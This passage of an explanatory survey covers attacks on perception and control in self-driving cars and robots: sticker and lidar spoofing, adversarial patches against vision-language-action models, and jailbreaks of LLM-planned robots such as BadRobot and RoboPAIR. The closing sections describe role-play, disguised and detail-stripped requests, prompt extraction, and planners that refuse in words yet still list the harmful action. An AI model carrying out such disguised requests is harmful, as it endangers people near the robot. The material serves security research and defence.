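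Suppose a tracker passes an object to the planner after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. If a poster makes the detector report a false pedestrian in three frames, miss it in the fourth and report it again in the next three, the pedestrian never reaches the planner. If the car is already tracking a stop sign and a sticker hides the sign for five frames, a detection in the sixth resets the count of misses, and the car keeps tracking the sign. To remove the sign, the attacker has to hide it for six consecutive frames and then prevent four consecutive detections until the car can no longer stop in time.

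The table gives the chance of hiding a sign throughout a given run of frames, if the frames are independent.

| Chance of hiding the sign in one frame | Six frames in a row | 60 frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 89% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

Real frames are not independent, since a sticker that fails at one distance tends to fail in every frame taken near that distance. A high average success rate is therefore little use to the attacker if the system reliably detects the sign along one stretch of road.

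*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used the 60-frame setting, or two seconds of video at 30 frames a second, and concluded that an attack that only hides objects would need a success rate above 98% to defeat the tracker. The paper's own attack, *tracker hijacking*, instead makes the detector place an object slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches the shifted detection to the object because it is close to the predicted position, and calculates that the object is moving sideways. It continues to project this false movement after the attack ends, so a parked car may seem to pull out into the road for up to two seconds.

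In tests on 20 video clips, altering three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while hiding the object worked at most 25% of the time. However, the researchers edited recorded video, and a printed patch would have to shift the detection by the right amount and in the right direction from a moving viewpoint.

### The iCub's object recognition

Early research on robots tested single pictures, without a tracker. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, studied the iCub, a humanoid research robot that learns the names of objects from a human teacher. Its computer was too weak to retrain a deep network, so the robot used a fixed network, trained earlier on other photographs, to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers. A much simpler classifier then named the object from those numbers. The teacher's corrections changed only the classifier.

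The researchers computed gradients through both parts, back to the pixels. On sets of seven and 28 household objects, recognition got worse as they allowed larger changes to the pixels. Random changes of a fixed size moved the 4,096 numbers by an average distance of 0.022, while adversarial changes of the same size moved them by 2.386, more than 100 times as far.

As a defence, the researchers made the classifier reject any picture whose numbers from the fixed network were far from those of every known object, so that the robot could ask its teacher instead. This worked well against small changes to a picture. Larger changes gave the picture almost the same numbers as genuine pictures of another object, so no adjustment to the classifier could separate them, and the network itself would have needed retraining.

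Melis and colleagues altered all the pictures digitally. In one example, they changed only the label on a bottle of detergent to imitate a sticker, but they never made the sticker or showed it to the robot. They also did not test whether misidentifying an object caused the robot to move incorrectly.

### Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put altered signs in front of a real camera. They optimised each pattern over many views of a stop sign, using real photographs and simulated distortions. One version covered the whole sign with a poster. Another used a few black and white stickers meant to look like graffiti or street art.

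They then filmed the signs with a phone on a car approaching at up to 20 mph from about 75 metres away. One classifier, trained on US signs, labelled the poster as a 45 mph speed limit in every frame tested and the stickered sign as one in 84.8% of frames. A second, trained mostly on German signs, labelled a stickered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 87.5% of frames.

These conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew their internals, and they cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the stickers produced the intended label only about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A car also has to detect the sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a 2017 reply, challenged the attack on this point. Eykholt's team soon reported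 an improved attack that fooled the YOLO detector.

### Whether the car still stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether such attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed signs from three published attacks and filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs and put those rates into a driving simulator that also had a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack caused the detectors to miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average. But the simulated car still stopped for the altered sign at speeds of 25 to 35 mph whenever it reliably stopped for an ordinary one.

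The 71.2% is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the detector missed the ordinary sign as well. Between 10 and 15 metres, it found the altered sign in 76.2% of frames and the ordinary one in 71.3%. The stickers had a clear effect only within 10 metres, which is too late because a car travelling at 30 mph must start braking about 15 metres before the sign to stop there. This distance is v²/2a, where the speed v is 13.4 metres a second and the braking rate a is 6 metres per second squared.

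Wang and colleagues then designed a stronger attack. At constant speed, a car takes most of its pictures of a sign while the sign is far away and looks small. A sign of width L at distance D appears with width

s = fL/D

where f is the camera's focal length. The number of frames at each apparent size is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had given all sizes equal weight during optimisation. The new one used the 1/s² weighting, and only for distances at which hiding the sign could still prevent the car from stopping. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. With the detector YOLOv5, the car ran the sign in 10% of simulated runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

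So the critics showed that the published stop-sign attacks were badly designed for moving cars, but not that a tracker makes a car safe. Some older attacks did affect driving. A T-shirt pattern meant to hide pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs before the redesign and 82% after it. But all these attackers knew the detector's internals.

### Tests on cars from the showroom

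Members of the same group later tried the stop-sign attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They did not know the cars' internals, so they computed the patterns against public detectors. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, three times each. In 28 combinations, the car showed the correct sign on its display every time. In the other two, both on the same car, the attack hid a stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred the attacks between research models.

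Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it. The researchers showed a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, and the cars still reacted to it. This makes hiding a sign much harder, because one detection is enough to store it. If an attack has a probability p of fooling the car at each of n independent moments, its chances of success are:

hiding a real sign: pⁿ

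creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5 and n at 10, the chance of hiding a sign is about 0.1%, and the chance of creating a false one is 99.9%. The memory that protects against hidden signs therefore makes false signs more dangerous. The researchers did not test false signs on the cars.

Memory probably does not explain most of the failures. The only car that an attack fooled had this memory, while the only car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it. More likely, the attacks failed because the cars' own detectors differ from the public ones, a problem that also limits transfer attacks on face matchers. The cars drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave them far more time to detect each sign than in traffic. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often these attacks would work at normal speed, but they do show that success against one car does not reliably predict success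 against another.

### A false lane marking

A sticker on the road can mislead a car for as long as it is in the camera's view. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S with software from 2018. The researchers first tried to stop the car from detecting a lane line. They succeeded only with patches they thought any driver would notice, and concluded that lane recognition was robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

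They then tried the opposite and put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, treated them as a continuation of its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. A network that can recognise a worn line from a few fragments may also detect a line in a few stickers. The stickers stayed in place as the car approached, so the false line would have looked consistent from frame to frame, and a consistency check would not have removed it.

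Tencent Keen Security Lab had broken into the car's computer to study its vision software, but an attacker could place the stickers without that access. The researchers reported no success rate. According to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, Tesla objected that the researchers had altered the road around the car, and noted that the driver has to step in when Autopilot makes a mistake. The software dates from 2018, so the test does not show how a current Tesla would react.

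### False returns from a lidar

A lidar times how long a laser pulse takes to come back. If c is the speed of light and t the delay, the distance is

d = ct/2

A lidar pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has reflected off an object 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse of the same wavelength arrives after 67 nanoseconds, the lidar may record a point at 10 metres, because the sensor cannot distinguish that pulse from a reflection. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that early attackers could only create points farther away than their own equipment, while later ones could also create closer points.

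The attack works only if the learned detector mistakes the false points for an object. Distant or half-hidden cars return few points, so the detector has to recognise objects from limited data, and a small cluster of the right shape may be enough to fool it. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), attackers have replayed recordings of real objects and used optimisation to find patterns that need fewer points. Another attack adds points that stop the detector from marking a real object. *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) cites a study in which false returns made a car brake in one scenario and kept a car stationary in another.

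Some newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random or give their pulses a recognisable pattern. If the firing time varies by 100 nanoseconds and the attacker cannot predict it, the false points scatter over 15 metres and no longer form the shape of a car. Zhang and colleagues say it is still difficult to create a false object within five metres of a vehicle that has a modern sensor. They think a moving false object farther away is more practical, because the prediction stage may calculate that the object is about to cross the vehicle's path and make the vehicle brake. Their analysis relies on expert judgement about how errors spread, and they tested only some of the attacks they propose.

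An attacker can jam a lidar without precise timing by sending pulses much faster than the lidar does, which replaces the real points with random ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier tests in which vehicles missed pedestrians despite the protections in modern lidars. It proposes using the sensor's full record of the returning light to recover the scene. A vehicle should at least be able to notice that its lidar data has turned to noise and slow down, but it would have no such sign that a convincing false car was fake.

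### Shifting the robot's position on its map

Lidar attacks can also make a robot misjudge its own position. Many mobile robots use *simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM), which builds a map while tracking the robot's place in it. The software looks for the movement that best aligns each new scan with earlier ones. Suppose 80 real points suggest that the robot has not moved and 20 false points suggest that it has moved one metre. The simplest method, least squares, chooses the shift x that minimises

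80x² + 20(x − 1)²

Errors of 0.2 metres can add up over many scans. Better software discards points that disagree strongly with the rest. Older attacks often failed on city streets and in furnished rooms because the software had many real points to compare there. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) improved the success rate in such places by changing the false points over time to suit the way the software aligns scans.

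They also propose a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with one from inertial sensors, which the laser does not affect. They report that the defence detected the attacks and reduced the position error. Inertial estimates drift over time, so they are better for catching a sudden false movement than for correcting a slow one.

### What sensor fusion can and cannot stop

Combining several sensors, known as *sensor fusion*, forces an attacker to do more, but the amount of extra work depends on how the readings are combined. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 30% of the time and the lidar 30% of the time, independently. If the car registers an obstacle only when both sensors detect it, the attacker can create a false obstacle 9% of the time but hide a real one 51% of the time, because fooling either sensor is enough to hide it. If the car registers an obstacle when either sensor detects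 it, the attacker can create a false one 51% of the time and hide a real one 9% of the time. Most systems combine the readings in a more complicated way, but they still have to trade false braking against missed obstacles. Zhang and colleagues treat overcoming fusion as a condition for a successful attack, since a false reading gets through only if it outweighs the other sensors.

Fusion helps most when the sensors measure the same thing in different ways. A camera can show that the road is empty where a lidar detects a car. Lidar is much less help against a stickered stop sign, because the stickers change the sign's appearance but not its shape. For painted lane lines, the best check may be a map. The car that Tencent Keen Security Lab tested chose its lane from camera data alone, and the researchers argued that it should have recognised that the false line led into oncoming traffic. A detailed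 map would make such errors easier to detect, and could also show a stop sign that the camera had missed. But road crews move signs and repaint lanes, so a car that always used its map over its camera would make mistakes even without an attacker.

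## Patches and sensor signals that misdirect learned robot controllers

A self-driving car usually has a tracker and a planner between its vision models and its motors. In some robots, a single learned model takes the camera image and outputs the next movement, so an attacker who changes the image can change the movement without getting past any later stage.

### Controllers trained by trial and error

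In *reinforcement learning*, a model called a *policy* learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies that played four Atari games from screen pixels. A game has no correct label for each frame, so they treated the policy's preferred action as the correct one and used the fast gradient sign method to make it less likely. Changes too small for a person to notice cut the scores sharply. The attack also worked, though less well, when they computed the changes using a separately trained policy instead of the one under attack.

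Few attackers can edit a robot's input pixel by pixel, but some can change what it observes by moving around in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents to beat simulated humanoids at simple sports. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker collapsed and lay on the ground in an odd position without trying to block, and the runner often fell over too. Training this blocker took less than 3% as many steps as training the runner. The runner did much better when it could not observe the blocker's position, so the harm came mainly from what it observed and not from physical contact. These policies received body positions as numbers instead of camera images, but the result showed that odd behaviour can work as an adversarial example.

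### How a picture and an instruction become a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can do a wider range of tasks because it builds on a network trained on pictures and text from the internet. Its visual encoder divides the camera picture into small squares and turns each into an embedding. The words of the instruction become embeddings of the same length. A language model processes both together, and an action decoder turns the result into a movement. The robot repeats this with each new picture until the task is finished.

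OpenVLA, the open-source model that most of this research attacks, produces seven numbers at each step:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δα, Δβ, Δγ, gripper)

OpenVLA controls a robot arm by outputting seven numbers. The first three shift the robot's hand, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and picks one, much as a classifier picks a label. If the range runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide.

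Other models don't divide movements into bins. OpenVLA-OFT, a retuned version of OpenVLA, calculates the movement directly. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a series of movements. Both also use a second camera on the robot's wrist.

An attacker can also mislead a VLA with words or corrupt its training data, but a patch or a sensor signal changes only what the robot perceives.

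### Wrong direction, frozen motion or a chosen action

An ordinary attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. For a robot arm, shifting the model's output to the neighbouring bin alters the movement by less than 1% of its range, and the arm will probably still pick up its target. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces three attack objectives that account for the size and direction of the movement.

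The first aims for the largest possible deviation. For each number that the attacker wants to change, the patch should minimise

( Σ pₖvₖ − a_far )²

Here vₖ is the movement that bin k represents, pₖ is the probability the model assigns to that bin, and a_far is the end of the range farther from the correct movement. If the correct value is 0.2 on a range from −1 to 1, a_far is −1. The weighted average changes smoothly as the patch changes, so the attacker can follow its gradient even while the most likely bin stays the same.

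The second objective concerns the direction in which the hand travels. If a is the correct shift in x, y and z and a′ is the shift with the patch in view, the attacker minimises

α cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖

The first term is lowest when the hand moves in exactly the opposite direction, and the second falls as the two movements grow farther apart. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms.

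With the third objective, which is targeted, the attacker chooses a value for one or more of the seven numbers and makes the corresponding bin as likely as possible. Most tests used zero, which stops movement along the chosen axis.

### One patch in the simulator and on a real arm

Each patch covered 5% of the picture, and the researchers optimised it over many pictures with random rotation and shear. They tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times.

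Without a patch, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of attempts. A patch of random noise reduced this to 71.7%. With the largest-deviation patch, applied to all three position axes, it completed none. It completed 10.3% with the opposite-direction patch and none with the targeted patch set to stop all movement along the three position axes. When the targeted patch was set to stop only the rotation around one axis, OpenVLA still completed 32.4% of attempts, because many tasks don't need that rotation.

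A standard attack that only made the correct bins less likely was enough to make the robot fail without the new objectives, cutting its success rate to 0.5%. The largest-deviation patch caused bigger errors, moving the three position values by an average of 17.9% of the greatest possible error, compared with 11.4% for the standard attack. The targeted patch also gave the attacker some control. When the researchers chose nonzero values for one axis, the model's output was on average within about 0.13 of the chosen value.

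Wang and colleagues label another set of results "physical". They computed these patches using a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, but again tested them on the simulated robot. With the largest-deviation patch, the robot still never succeeded. Success rates rose to 29.3% with the opposite-direction patch and 13.4% with the patch that stopped movement.

They also ran 100 trials with a real arm watched by one fixed camera. The tasks included putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. They used only tasks that the robot could do without the patch, and the largest-deviation patch made it fail about 43% of the time. With 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 33% to 53%. They report no real-arm trials with a harmless patch, so some of these failures may be due to having any unfamiliar object in view.

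Some of the patches look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too few types of robots and camera positions. Such a model may misidentify the patch as part of the robot's arm, which would explain why the robot's movements go so badly wrong.

### Patches for models the attacker knows less about

The patches transferred poorly to LLaRA, a different kind of VLA, where the largest increase in failure rate ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the tasks. An attacker who doesn't know which model a robot uses would therefore need a different method. Later researchers have found three ways to reduce what the attacker has to know.

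*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes EDPA, a patch attack that requires only the weights of the encoders that turn the picture and the instruction into embeddings. The patch is designed to move the picture's embeddings as far as possible from where they would be without it, and to change how closely they match the instruction's embeddings. Although the attack ignores the arm's movements, OpenVLA failed every task. Several VLAs start from the same few published encoders, so an attacker might guess the right one, but fine-tuning for a particular robot can change its weights. In these tests, the attacker had the exact encoder that the robot used.

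Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, computed a patch against OpenVLA and used it on other models. They found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's image embeddings from another's, so a large change to the first model's embeddings should cause a noticeable change in the second's. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, optimises the patch to change the embeddings greatly, draw the language model's attention and resemble words such as "put" or "left". During optimisation, it also adds faint noise that counteracts the patch, which favours patterns that work despite the noise.

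The attack's main idea, displacing the embeddings, contributes more than the additions. Removing it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing the attention term, the word term or the opposing noise raised the rate by only one or two points, which could easily be chance in 400 attempts.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DURA, an attack that uses only the robot's outputs. It starts with an ordinary picture and alters it gradually with an image generator, so the patch keeps looking like a natural object or scene. At each stage the attacker tries several random variations, sends the model pictures that contain them, and measures how close the resulting movements come to the one the attacker wants. The average of the variations, weighted by their results, gives a direction for the next change. This is a form of zeroth-order optimisation.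 The attacker must be able to submit many pictures and see the planned movements, which is easy with a copy of the software but difficult with a robot in somebody else's factory.

The table compares task success in LIBERO. A harmless patch means random noise, except in the last row, where it means an ordinary picture.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Model controlling the robot | No patch | Harmless patch | Attack patch |
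|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation | OpenVLA's internals | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0% |
| Opposite direction | OpenVLA's internals | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 71.7% | 10.3% |
| Movement stopped | OpenVLA's internals | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0% |
| EDPA | The robot's own encoders | OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| EDPA | The robot's own encoders | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| EDPA | The robot's own encoders | π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |
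| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA's internals | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.3% | not reported | 5.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA's internals | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task set | 97.0% | not reported | 43.5% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA's internals | π0 | 92.0% | not reported | 86.0% |
| DURA | The robot's outputs | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |

The two UPA-RFAS results for OpenVLA-OFT are the strongest evidence that a patch can transfer, but OpenVLA-OFT is derived from OpenVLA. On π0, which has a different design and training data, the patch lowered success by only six points. Random noise lowered π0's success by about five points in the EDPA tests, so UPA-RFAS may have done little more than distract the robot. A version of the patch computed from real-robot recordings lowered success by 8.5 points. EDPA lowered π0's success much more, but it had access to π0's own encoders. It also pasted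 a separate patch into each camera's picture independently, which a single object on a table cannot reproduce.

Reported attack success rates can overstate an attack's effect because harmless patches also cause failures. An ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. Han and colleagues count every failure as a successful attack, and by that measure an adapted version of the older targeted attack, also restricted to the model's outputs, succeeded in 42.3% of attempts, hardly more than the harmless picture. DURA's 86% is clearly better, but it is also a count of failed tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often the arm made the movement that the attacker wanted.

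Two teams tested random-noise patches on OpenVLA and got success rates of 71.7% and 53.3%. The patches were the same size, so the difference may come from where they were placed in the image. A gap this large makes small differences between attacks in separate papers hard to interpret.

### Interference with cameras and microphones

An attacker with equipment near the robot can disturb its sensors without knowing anything about the model. Lu, Chen and colleagues tested six attacks on cameras and two on microphones in *Phantom Menace*. They recorded or reconstructed the effects of each attack, added them to a simulator's images or instructions, and tried the attacks on a real robot arm.

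The camera attacks disturb different parts of the process:

- A strong laser saturates the sensor and blinds it, while a projector adds a false image to the scene.
- Many cameras read a picture row by row, so a flickering laser lights only some of the rows and produces coloured stripes.
- Electromagnetic interference corrupts the picture on its way from the sensor to the computer. It can cause coloured stripes or join parts of two frames together.
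- Ultrasound shakes the motion sensor that some cameras use for image stabilisation. The camera then corrects for a movement that never happened and blurs the picture.

OpenVLA was the most vulnerable of the four models in the simulator. At the highest strength, laser blinding and ultrasonic blur stopped it from completing any task. π0 did much better, and the researchers suggest its extra camera helped or it had partly memorised which movements go with which scene. Its advantage largely disappeared on the real arm, where each result comes from ten attempts at moving a block. The simulator figures below are averages over the four LIBERO task sets at the highest strength.

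| Camera attack | π0, simulator | π0, real arm | OpenVLA-OFT, simulator | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 | 97% | 8 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0 of 10 | 48% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 91% | 1 of 10 | 93% | 1 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 93% | 6 of 10 | 96% | 0 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 76% | 0 of 10 | 66% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 76% | 3 of 10 | 83% | 0 of 10 |
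| Ultrasonic blur | 61% | 1 of 10 | 45% | 0 of 10 |

Interference can make robots fail in both simulated and physical tests, but the failures were far more frequent in the physical ones. Across the six camera attacks, π0 completed about 75% of simulated tasks and 11 of 60 real ones. A variant, π0-fast, also completed about 75% in the simulator, but none of the 60 real ones. Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the simulated and physical results agree closely.

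The real task differed from the simulated one, and the models had learned it from only one hour of recordings, which may have made them more fragile. The real interference may also have been stronger than the simulated version. Ten attempts are too few for precise estimates, since a robot that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, but the gap is too large and consistent to be chance.

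Under attack, the real arm dropped objects, picked up the wrong ones, hit its surroundings or moved erratically. Drops and collisions could break something, while picking up the wrong block mostly wastes time.

The microphone attacks show how much each model relies on its instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction to simulate jamming, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of one set of tasks, where the objects in view were enough to identify the task. It completed only 10.2% of another set, where several instructions could fit the same scene. In the simulator, an injected command to stay still stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost every time, while π0 still completed 78% of tasks. The researchers attribute OpenVLA-OFT's greater vulnerability to the injected command to the fact that it follows instructions better.

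### Training on attacked pictures

Both *Phantom Menace* and the EDPA paper propose adversarial fine-tuning as a defence. For *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues retrained the whole VLA on data of which 30% contained simulated camera attacks. The table gives OpenVLA's average success under medium-strength attacks.

| Camera attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Laser blinding | 52.5% | 70.4% |
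| Projected image | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 42.6% | 61.6% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Laser stripes | 24.4% | 68.2% |
| Ultrasonic blur | 0.1% | 44.4% |

The defence worked well against coloured stripes and blinding but hardly at all against projected images. OpenVLA-OFT was more robust to begin with and improved further, from 68% to 97% under ultrasonic blur. The researchers tested the retrained models only on the six kinds of attack used in training, so the results don't show how well the defence works against new kinds. They also give no results for retrained models at the highest attack strength or on a real arm.

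Xu and colleagues retrained only the visual encoder. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, v a normal picture and v′ the same picture with a patch, training minimises

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the embeddings of normal pictures as they were. The second pulls the embeddings of patched pictures towards those of normal ones, so the rest of the model can stay unchanged. The patch keeps changing during training, and the computer regularly replaces it with a new random one, because an encoder trained on a single patch might learn to ignore only that one.

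With the new encoder, OpenVLA's success against EDPA rose from zero to 34%. Success also rose from about 3% to 22% against the largest-deviation patch and to 39% against the opposite-direction patch, though neither was used in the training. Success without a patch fell by about 1.5 points, to 73%. The robot still failed most of the time when a patch was present, and on LIBERO's longest tasks it completed 9% of attempts against EDPA, compared with 51% without a patch. If these patches date from before the retraining, an attacker who computes new ones against the retrained encoder can expect to do better.

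Some simpler defences alter the picture before the model receives it. Wang and colleagues tried compressing the image, blurring it, adding noise and reducing the number of colours, but their patches still worked against most of these defences. These methods remove fine detail, but a patch that covers 5% of the picture doesn't depend on fine detail alone.

### How far simulator results carry to real arms

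In the simulator, the researchers usually paste a patch into the picture at a fixed place where it doesn't cover the objects that the robot needs. This is fairly realistic when the camera is fixed, because a real sticker on the table would also keep the same position, size and angle in the picture. That makes a robot arm an easier target than a car driving towards a sign. However, a pasted patch has perfect colours and even lighting, and the arm never passes in front of it. A wrist camera is harder to attack because the sticker's position and size in the picture change whenever the arm moves.

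Lu and colleagues give two reasons why patches do less damage outside the simulator. Real pictures contain more clutter, blur and noise, so a patch has to work under more varied conditions. Real robots also smooth their movements, and their joints can partly compensate for mistakes, so a few wrong commands may have little effect. Their own UPA-RFAS patch still made a real robot fail in all nine trials, three for each of three tasks. The results show that the transfer is possible, but they are little evidence of how often it would work in another room or with another robot.

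Simulation can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effect. The largest-deviation patch caused 100% failure in simulation but about 43% on a real arm, while the sensor attacks on π0 were more effective in reality than in simulation. Part of the difference may be that sensor interference doesn't have to remain effective through printing and lighting, since it damages the image inside the camera or as the light arrives.

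A failed task is also a poor measure of danger. LIBERO counts an attempt as a failure if time runs out, so an arm that stands still fails just like one that smashes a plate. The size of the wrong movements is a better guide to possible injuries, but a large error in the model's output need not cause a violent movement. Industrial robots can have limits on speed and force, and zones they may not enter while people are nearby. These limits still apply when a patch has misled the model, provided they run in separate software and don't rely on the same camera. They can prevent a hard blow to a person but not a dropped object, since opening the gripper takes neither speed nor force.

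## Spoken and written instructions that misdirect robots

If a robot takes orders in ordinary language, an attacker may be able to misdirect it with words alone. The attacker can speak or type them to the robot, or put them on a sign in view of its camera.

### From a request to a list of actions

A VLA turns an instruction directly into movements. In another common design, a language model acts as a *planner*, which breaks a request into steps that conventional software carries out. In an example from Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, someone asks a robot to bring an apple to a cutting board and cut it. The planner lists steps such as finding the apple, putting it on the board, grabbing the knife and cutting.

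The developer gives the planner a fixed list of actions to choose from. The list for the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, has 24 actions. The planner often returns both a reply for the robot to speak and a list of actions for it to perform. Limiting the available actions gives less protection than one might expect, because harmless actions can be combined into a harmful task, such as spying on someone by walking, lying down and taking pictures.

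### Why a refusal may not stop the robot

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly with conversation in mind. A chatbot does harm through the information it gives, so the subject of a request is often enough to show that it should refuse. But whether a robot's movement is harmful depends on the surroundings. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* that walking forward is harmless unless somebody is in the way.

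*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested planners based on five language models with 277 harmful requests for physical actions. When asked directly, GPT-4-turbo planned the harmful action in 25% of cases on average. It did so for 1% of pornographic requests and 3% of those that violated privacy, but for 79% of requests for sabotage. One likely reason is that chatbots learn to refuse requests involving pornography or privacy violations, while a request to break something can sound like an ordinary household task.

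Splitting the answer into a spoken reply and a list of actions creates another weakness. The model sometimes refused in its reply but still listed the action, so a robot could carry out a request it had just declined. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training that contains far more ordinary language than code.

They tested three ways of exploiting these weaknesses. The first puts the request inside a role-play, the second uses the mismatch between words and actions, and the third describes the movement without naming its harmful result. The table gives the share of requests that led the planner to produce the harmful action.

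| Planner's model | Direct request | Role-play | Mismatch | Result not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

The attacker needs no access to the model beyond talking to the robot. Older tricks for getting chatbots to break their rules did worse than simply asking, with success rates averaging 1% to 14%. The model often accepted the harmful request but responded as if it were not controlling a robot, producing talk instead of actions.

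No robot moved in the tests in the table. The researchers also tried their attacks on two real robot arms controlled through GPT-4-turbo, using 35 requests for each attack. The arms carried out about 69% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 23% when the researchers asked directly.

### RoboPAIR's three targets

Attackers can also automate the search for wording that a robot accepts. Robey and colleagues developed RoboPAIR, in which one language model rewrites a harmful request and the robot's model answers it. A third model scores how fully the answer complies, and a fourth checks whether the robot could execute it. RoboPAIR uses the scores to guide the next attempt and makes at most ten attempts. Two human experts also checked the results.

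The researchers tested three systems under different assumptions about access:

- Dolphins is a driving model from NVIDIA whose internals are public. The researchers gave it seven short traffic videos. Success meant that it produced a dangerous plan, and no car was involved.
- The Jackal is a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, which the researchers used with a GPT-4o planner. The attacker knew the developer's instructions and the system's design but could not change the lower-level software. Success meant that the robot executed actions towards the harmful goal.
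- The Go2 takes spoken requests and apparently sends them to GPT-3.5. The attacker could only talk to it, and success meant that it physically performed the action.

Each system faced seven harmful tasks, five times each. The table shows how many of the 35 trials succeeded. RoboPAIR is based on PAIR, an older method for attacking chatbots.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
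| Repeated with fewer details | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

RoboPAIR's perfect score is less striking than the results for the two simpler methods. Leaving out details that revealed the purpose of a request worked in at least 32 of 35 trials, so an attacker hardly needed an automated method to misdirect these robots. PAIR did much worse because it often asked for stories or led the model to invent actions that weren't available to the robot.

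Repeated trials of one task tend to give the same result, so the 35 trials, five for each of seven tasks, provide little more evidence than seven would. If seven out of seven independent tasks succeed, the true success rate for similar tasks could still be as low as 65%. The danger was also partly staged, as when the Go2 "delivered a bomb" by walking a metre and sitting down.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, says that such methods require a lot of computation and significant access to the target. The objection about computation seems weak for RoboPAIR, which made at most ten attempts per trial. Penn Engineering, the researchers' own institution, says that it needed only days to reach a 100% success rate on all three systems. The objection about access is stronger, because even for the Go2, the researchers first got the robot to reveal the developer's instructions, then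 used them to prepare their requests on a computer. They also needed to be near the Jackal and the Go2.

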